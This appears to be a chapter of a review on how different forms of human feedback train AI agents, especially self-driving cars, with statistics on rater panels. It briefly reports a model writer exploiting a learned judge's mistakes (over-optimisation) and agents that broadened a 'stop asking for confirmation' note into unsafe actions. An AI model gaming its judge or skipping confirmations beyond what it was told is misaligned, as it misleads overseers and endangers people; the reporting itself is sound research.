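Commenting also took 11.3% less time per question, including the typing. When people judge text, writing feedback is much slower than stating a preference, but watching a robot takes time, and a comment requires watching one movement instead of two. The same should hold for driving. With clips of 30 to 40 seconds, like REvolve's, a rater who watches two drives one after the other spends about an extra half-minute before choosing, which is long enough to write a sentence.

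### When one form gets people to say more

Yang et al. and Basu et al. gave both methods the same number of questions. Outside an experiment, people decide how much feedback to give, and the form of the feedback may influence that decision.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared ratings with suggestions in Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Ten people could press a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and ten others could press a key to suggest its next one, left or right. The people making suggestions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those giving ratings, and their advice was more accurate.

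The set-up favoured suggestions, because Bignold and colleagues explained the best strategy beforehand and there were only two possible suggestions. One of their supporting results, that people making suggestions found the car better at following advice, is also weak. They call it significant, but the p-value was 0.1146 and they set the significance threshold at exactly 0.1146.

They point out that a verdict has a different advantage in that people can give one without knowing the solution. A passenger can be certain that a merge was frightening but have no idea what the car should have done.

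### Critiques for training a judge

Experiments on text can use far more feedback than robot studies, partly because a stronger language model often takes the place of a human expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write short stories. As the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 gave each story a detailed critique and a score. The researchers used this feedback to train a second copy of Qwen3-8B as a judge, and trained the first copy to write stories the judge would rate highly. As the stories changed, they collected new feedback and updated the judge.

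Training the writer directly on the expert's scores took roughly 150,000 graded stories and raised its score by 39 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of that improvement the methods that needed fewer graded stories achieved.

| How the judge learned | Stories the expert graded | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | a few, to decide when to stop | 8% |
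| A written grading guide based on critiques | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Retraining on full critiques, small dataset | about 7,500 | about 80% |
| Retraining on full critiques, large dataset | about 50,000 | 100% |

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the last row. Within 200 training steps of every update, the stories started getting worse by the expert's standards. The writer had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as over-optimisation. The judges trained on full critiques were much more robust, so the researchers could leave 500 to 800 steps between updates.

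The judge trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. This difference complicates what looks like strong evidence for critiques, because writing before scoring could have made a judge more robust even if it had never seen the expert's words.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers a cleaner test, with critiques written by people. One version rewarded the judge for writing critiques that resembled the human ones, and the other did not. The reward improved results on all seven benchmarks. The published averages are 0.648 with the reward and 0.616 without it, but the seven individual scores with the reward average only 0.634, so the gain is modest, probably closer to 2 points than 3.

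Ye and Benton found further evidence in favour of critiques, since a judge that learned from them without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. Critiques helped less when used in a written guide for a stronger model. On a second task, planning research experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved about 35% of the possible improvement with a guide and 39% with only the basic grading instructions. Retraining its judge on full critiques achieved all of it. Each method had only one or two runs, so small differences between them mean little.

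### Training on the critique itself

A model can also learn from critiques without a judge that turns them into rewards. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on maths and general reasoning problems in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*.

In the first stage, the model answers each problem several times, and GPT-5-nano writes critiques of some of the answers. The model then trains on the critique, the problem and the answer, in that order. It learns which sorts of answer go with critiques such as "correct and clear" or "incoherent". In the second stage, the researchers put a positive critique in front of a new problem, and the model writes an answer to match. GPT-5-nano then critiques that answer, and the model trains on the new critique, whether or not it is positive. The cycle then repeats.

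In the ideal case, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(original probability of the answer) × (probability that it would receive this critique).

For example, suppose a model gives a sloppy answer 90% of the time and a good one 10%, and the critique "correct and clear" follows 5% of the sloppy answers and 60% of the good ones. Sloppy answers with that critique then make up 4.5% of all answers, and good answers with it make up 6%. When the model receives the critique before answering, the good answer's share therefore rises from 10% to 57%.

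| Training | Feedback | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Copying correct answers | right or wrong | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage | words | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Copying correct answers, then reinforcement learning | both of the above | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | words | 38.7% | 47.8% |

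Critiques worked about as well as scores here, but not clearly better. Changing how many updates the model made between batches of new answers moved the maths result for critiques from 35.3% to 38.7%, a difference more than ten times as large as the lead critiques had over reinforcement learning. Despite the paper's title, the method also used some ratings. Luo and colleagues selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as positive.

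Training on critiques in the style of an ordinary user gave a score of 32.8% on maths, compared with 35.3% for critiques in the style of a professional reviewer. The ordinary-user critiques were therefore less useful, but still much better than no training.

The other finding is that answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable when the positive critiques included praise for being concise. Short answers received praise, so the model learned to write even shorter ones. A driving agent trained on praise for "gentle" driving could slow down in the same way until it held up traffic.

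### The case for ratings

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi call natural language the more informative form of feedback, and these experiments mostly support that claim. But the experiments concern how quickly an agent learns, and developers also need to know whether it has improved.

Ye and Benton based each grading guide on an expert's critiques of ten stories, but they used the expert's scores on 800 stories to choose among 20 candidate guides. The expert also scored another 100 stories every 50 training steps so that they could detect over-optimisation. In the methods based on guides, most of the expert's work went into this scoring.

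Written critiques would be a poor substitute for those scores because, before comparing two guides, someone would have to read 800 of them and decide what each one implied about overall quality. A language model could do this, but it might misinterpret some.

In practice, systems sometimes misinterpret even simple remarks. In tests on new sentences and movements, Yang and colleagues' system pointed the arrow the wrong way about one time in six. Their language model was small and is now old, so current models should do better. Clicking on one of two videos needs no interpretation, although people sometimes click the wrong one.

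### What changes on the road

The robot and text experiments leave out several difficulties of driving. The first is judging how large a change the expert wants. Yang and colleagues train every arrow to have a length of about 1, so their system has little way to distinguish "a little slower" from "much slower". This hardly mattered for the spoon, since the robot only had to choose among 32 recorded movements. On a road, passing a cyclist with 0.5 m to spare is very different from passing with 1.5 m, and "leave more room" could lead to either.

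Timing also matters more in driving than in story writing, where a critique can come later. In Abi Nader and colleagues' studies, recording and interpreting a remark took between 2.8 and 6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 39 to 83 m. They expect smaller models and faster speech recognition to bring this below a second. Until then, spoken feedback is better suited to guiding the car at the next junction than at the current one.

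Serious driving faults are also rare. If an agent mishandles one drive in a hundred, only about 2% of random pairs will include the fault, so 1,000 comparisons will yield about 20 useful ones. A comment can convey more about the fault than a comparison does, but someone still has to be watching when it happens. Collecting critiques on the scale of the text experiments would also take a lot of expert time. At one minute each, 7,500 critiques would take 125 hours.

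Finally, misreading a critique is more dangerous in driving than in story writing, because the car may hit someone. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for a rating after the agent changes in response to a critique. They can show the expert who wrote the critique the old and new drives in a simulator and ask which is better. Answering takes one click, and it would reveal a change in the wrong direction before the car went back on the road.

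### Matching the form to the job

To find out what is wrong with a car's left turns, a developer should ask people to comment in their own words. Ratings can show that left turns are worse than right turns, but not why. A checklist of reasons is a good compromise once the common faults are known, though it cannot reveal a fault that isn't on the list.

Words are less reliable for setting the size of the change. An expert who can judge speed may say "take it at 20 km/h", but most passengers will only say "slower". If a driver has corrected the car by hand, the developer can start from the speed or distance in the recording. Otherwise, the developer can produce versions that turn at 18, 22 and 26 km/h and let people choose.

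Asking people to choose is also the natural way to compare two finished versions. *From Words to Wheels* (2024) used such choices to test driving styles that its system generated from spoken or written commands. Ten licensed drivers judged 1,000 events, and in 72% of them they found the generated style matched the command better than a standard driving model did. A slight preference takes many answers to confirm. If people prefer the new left turn 60% of the time, a developer needs about 200 independent comparisons for a good chance of showing that the preference is real.

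None of this is enough to justify releasing the car, because the better of two versions may still be dangerous. The release decision needs pass-or-fail verdicts against fixed criteria, on many drives that the developer did not use for training. If the car completes 3,000 representative drives without a serious fault, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious faults is below one in 1,000 drives. Comments are still useful at this stage because the criteria may omit something important. A single credible report that the car nearly hit a cyclist should delay the release, even if the average rating is high.

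## Whether feedback from a few people holds for others

An expert might tell a driving agent to take left turns at 20 km/h instead of 30. The agent slows down and the expert approves, but the next passenger presses "not satisfied". The passenger may prefer faster turns, or the expert may have been watching a drive in the rain and the road is now dry. The advice may also have been bad from the start, because a slower turn leaves the car in other drivers' way for longer. Crossing 15 m of oncoming lanes takes 2.7 seconds at 20 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 30.

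Each explanation needs a different fix. If tastes differ, the car needs a setting that passengers can change. If the advice only suits wet roads, someone has to add that condition. If the expert was wrong, developers should delete the advice. The passenger's verdict looks the same in all three cases, so developers can't tell from it which fix to make.

*Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models* warns about feedback from a limited group, mainly because aggressive and defensive drivers have different tastes and judge the same manoeuvre differently. The paper doesn't measure this risk, but some of it follows from simple statistics.

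### What five opinions are worth

Say four out of five experts approve of how an agent merges. The obvious estimate is that 80% of all such experts would approve. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a percentage from a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the share who approve, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For four out of five, it runs from 38% to 96%, so most experts might actually disapprove. For 40 out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

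Small panels can also produce lopsided votes by chance. If experts in general are evenly divided, a panel of five will split four to one or five to zero 37.5% of the time. If one expert in five holds a view, about a third of such panels will include nobody who holds it.

It is tempting to collect more judgements from the same five people, who already know the task, but this hardly helps. Someone who dislikes short gaps will dislike them in every clip, so each new rating from that person mostly repeats the last. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of judgements by the design effect,

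1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where *m* is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. If five raters give 100 judgements each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 20.8, and the 500 judgements are worth about 24 independent ones.

| Raters | Judgements each | Total | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
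| 10 | 50 | 500 | 46 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, five people can supply the equivalent of at most 25 independent judgements, however many ratings they give. The 0.2 is illustrative, but developers can estimate the real figure from the ratings they collect if they record who gave each one.

One researcher labelled all 1,166 of DriveCritic's test pairs. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, those labels are equivalent to about five independent opinions on what people in general prefer. They are still a large sample of that researcher's opinion, which may be enough for the test if the researcher is right.

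The same arithmetic applies to roads. If 500 people rate one left turn, developers learn a lot about that turn but little about other turns. Both formulas also assume a random sample of raters. If a company picks five of its own test drivers, the interval applies to its test drivers, not to the public.

Averaging can mislead even when the panel is perfectly representative. For example, if half of all passengers want to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front and half want 2.5, the average is 2.0 seconds. That gap suits nobody if people are only happy within 0.3 seconds of their ideal, whereas 1.5 seconds would suit half of them.

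Pairwise comparisons can completely hide the split between raters. If half want a gap of 1.5 seconds and half want 2.5, the vote between those two gaps is even. The vote between either gap and 2.0 seconds is also even, because each rater picks the option closer to the gap they want. A Bradley-Terry reward model would therefore give all three gaps the same reward, just as if nobody cared about the gap. But each person votes the same way every time, so the split is obvious when each rater's votes are viewed separately.

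### How people want a car to drive

Researchers often assumed that a self-driving car should copy its user's driving style. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 students. Each first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. They later returned as passengers and experienced four situations from the route in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

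The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out wobbles in the steering. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as the gap to the car in front and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). They mostly chose the style they believed was theirs (correlation 0.86), but they were often wrong about which style that was. The correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40, and in each situation between 46% and 67% of them failed to identify their own driving.

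The p-value is somewhat too low because the test treats about 60 choices as independent, although only 15 students made them. If the correlation between each student's choices were 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.05.

The students' preferences also varied a lot around the average. Nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own in at least one situation. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two situations: a left turn at traffic lights and a lane change around a slow car with fast traffic approaching. In another situation, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. So even one person's taste is hard to summarise as a single point on a scale from aggressive to defensive.

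These results are a reason to collect feedback from people riding in the car, because how someone drives may differ from how they want to be driven. SurrealDriver's experts described their own driving, and a takeover also records how a person drives.

Trust may also affect which driving style people want. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a study by Nojoumian and Craig in which people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, links the preferred style to both trust and the scenario. If so, first-time riders may ask for a more cautious car than they would want a month later. A company that recruits raters from its own staff, who presumably trust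 the car, may end up with a car that drives too briskly for the public.

Driving also varies between countries. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares motorway recordings from Germany, China and the USA. Speeds were mostly 54 to 162 km/h in the German recordings and below 90 km/h in the other two. The paper attributes such differences to driving culture, but some speeds were close to zero, which suggests that congestion explains part of the gap.

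Their model separates driving into a part common to all countries and a small part specific to each country. After training on German data, it needed only 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data to adjust the local part. In one example from China, the adjusted model's time to collision differed from the human driver's by 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 seconds for another type of model trained from scratch on 30% of the Chinese data.

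So adapting an agent to a new country may take much less local data than building a new one. But this model learns from how local people drive, and the students in the simulator often wanted to be driven differently. A local panel of passengers would still have to check the result.

### When one complaint spreads too far

Even if everyone agrees with a complaint about one left turn, the agent has to work out where else it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in text, with feedback such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A model with this request in its prompt tends to change its other answers too.

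Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, along with near misses, which look related but should get the same answer as before. For emojis, a near miss might be an email to a friend. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset. The model that needs correcting then answers everything, and revises its answers to the requests where the feedback applies. Training minimises

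L = L_DPO(feedback applies) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near misses).

The first term is direct preference optimisation, with each revised answer marked as better than the original. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train the model to keep giving its original answers elsewhere.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. They wrote half themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 is the maximum.

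| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference optimisation alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the other answers still changed about three-quarters as much as the ones the feedback concerned. The last column counts changes in either direction, so random variation inflates it a little. C3PO lost about a sixth of the intended improvement and reduced the unwanted change by 70%. (The paper's abstract gives 30%, which does not match these figures.)

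Training on preference pairs alone changed the model more in situations where the feedback did not apply than in those where it did. That should worry anyone who plans to fine-tune a driving agent only on a few dozen corrected turns.

C3PO relies on GPT-4's guess about which requests the person meant the feedback to cover, and trains the model to follow that guess. GPT-4 also wrote many of the test requests and graded most of the answers, so a good score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4 about where the feedback applies.

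Much stronger models still have trouble judging when a preference applies. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has enough credit to buy it in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from an urn in the second.

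When the models wrote their own answers, they got both situations right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They usually applied the preference in both. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%. When the models chose among four ready-made replies, seven of the eight got between 54% and 66% of pairs right. The two tests use different scoring, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a driving agent that picks from a list of manoeuvres may be less likely to misapply a remark than one that writes its own code.

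A model can overgeneralize feedback when it writes it down. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had language agents do small coding tasks, during which the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents saved notes for later sessions, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction. In simulated tasks with much higher stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of episodes, compared with under 1% without memory.

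Full transcripts of the chores usually did less harm than notes, but they still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Talk2Drive keeps the driver's actual comment together with the request, which is probably safer than a summary. If it had summarized the trip to urgent care as "likes fast driving", the car might hurry on the school run too. But the transcript results show that keeping the context doesn't guarantee that a model will take it into account.

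Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that they follow preferences less well in new situations where the same reason applies, although reminding them helps. A passenger who has complained about a fast left turn will want the car to slow down at the next roundabout too, without having to complain again.

### Writing the conditions down

The simplest way to find out which situations a comment applies to is to ask the person who made it. After "You took that left turn too fast", the car could ask, "On all turns, or only in the rain?" GPT-4 would then not have to guess, though a car that asked after every comment would soon become annoying.

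Saving the advice in terms of what bothered the passenger also helps. If it was the sideways force, a limit of 2 m/s² on sideways acceleration works at any junction, allowing about 20 km/h in a turn with a 15 m radius and 36 km/h in one with a 50 m radius. A fixed limit of 20 km/h would be needlessly slow in the wider turn. However, no limit on sideways acceleration will help if the passenger was bothered by an oncoming lorry.

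Someone then has to make sure the agent checks the condition. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model decide whether to apply a stored preference before answering. In Stephan and colleagues' experiment, a similar step halved the unwanted changes but also removed about 40% of the wanted ones. Newer models may lose fewer of the wanted changes. Where a condition is measurable, such as whether the wipers are on, ordinary software can check it instead and include the advice in the prompt only when it applies.

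### Testing with new people and new roads

Developers can identify the kind of failure by changing the raters and the roads separately. They start with the original raters judging drives on the original roads, then show the same drives to new raters. If the new raters are less satisfied, tastes probably differ. Next, they show the original raters drives on new roads. If those raters are less satisfied than before, the agent is probably applying the correction too broadly or too narrowly. REvolve tested new raters and new environments separately, but it measured success in the new environments with a formula instead of asking people.

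Neither comparison will reveal advice that was wrong from the start, because the expert who gave it is likely to approve of it again. To catch such advice, developers need other evidence, such as collisions, near misses, traffic law, or the opinion of a second expert who has not heard the first one's verdict.

Raters should also see a few clips twice. A person who gives the same clip a 4 and then an 8 is rating it unreliably, and averaging more ratings will help. If one person gives it a 4 both times and another gives it an 8 both times, they want different things. Both cases average 6, so they look the same in a dataset that stores only the average.

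### Preferences that people can read and edit

An agent can also show people what it has learned about them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this for choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas, with about 450 participants in each experiment. A language model proposed reasons for choosing one option over another, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each person made 20 choices, and the software used these to estimate how much each dimension mattered to them.

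Even when nobody saw the named dimensions, they predicted people's other choices more accurately than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Some participants also saw what the software inferred from each choice and could correct it. Keeping or deleting each inference raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not raise it for films. Changing the strength of each inference on a five-level scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the software had data from only a few choices, much as a car usually would after receiving three comments.

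Participants always preferred the summaries that used their corrections, even in the one case where the corrections had not improved accuracy. So a passenger may agree with the summary "You like short gaps and gentle braking" and still get a car that doesn't drive the way they want. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' planner shows how this could happen, since its descriptions did not always match the drive.

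The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator were bad at recognising their own driving, so they would presumably edit a summary of it to match how they wrongly believed they drove. But as passengers they usually preferred the style they believed was theirs, so an edited summary could be a better guide to what they want than a recording of how they drive. Nobody appears to have tested this in a car. A sensible test would let passengers edit the summary, then ride with the old and new settings without knowing which was which.

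### Personal settings inside fixed limits

If people's tastes really differ, a driving system can offer several styles. Bi and colleagues offer nine settings for motorway lane changes, with three levels each of aggressive, normal and conservative driving. They excluded settings that led to failed lane changes or took the car over the edge of the road, and capped acceleration and braking at 3 m/s² in the aggressive style and 2.5 m/s² in the conservative one.

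These limits make a misunderstanding less harmful. With similar examples in the prompt, seven language models matched direct requests to the right style 97% of the time on average, but indirect remarks only 82% of the time. A mistake would give the passenger a lane change that takes 2.5 seconds when they wanted one closer to 6, which is unpleasant but still within the range the researchers had tested.

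Bi and colleagues ranked the driving-style levels in one simple scenario, but the ranking did not fully hold on a simulated Austrian motorway. There, the strongest aggressive level changed lanes in 3.7 seconds and the weakest in 2.5, so a passenger who asked for a more aggressive style could have got a gentler one. Tests with real drivers, which they leave to future work, would probably have revealed this reversal quickly.

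Personal settings also don't account for people outside the car. A passenger may enjoy overtaking cyclists with half a metre to spare and rate the drive highly, but the cyclists don't get to rate it. Developers therefore can't set the limits from passengers' feedback alone, however many passengers they ask. A passenger can reasonably choose a following gap of 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, but not one of 0.5 seconds.

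### Where a few experts may be enough

The sampling calculations above are about opinion, but much of good driving is a matter of law or physics. To find out whether a manoeuvre is legal or leaves room to brake, developers need people who know the answer, and a few may well be enough.

If each of five experts is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same instructor, the majority will repeat it. One expert's advice in SurrealDriver, to keep about 10 m behind the car in front, may be a shared mistake of this kind, since other experienced drivers probably follow that closely too. A few experts with different backgrounds are therefore more useful than many from one training programme.

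Experts also need to know the local rules. Turning right at a red light is legal in most of the USA and illegal in much of Europe, so an American expert's approval of that manoeuvre doesn't apply in Berlin. Even experts who know the rules may not foresee every situation in which the agent will have to apply them. Five experts who agree about red lights may never have considered a junction where the lights have failed and a police officer is directing traffic. For questions of law and safety, developers should put much more effort into finding new situations to show the experts than into finding more experts.
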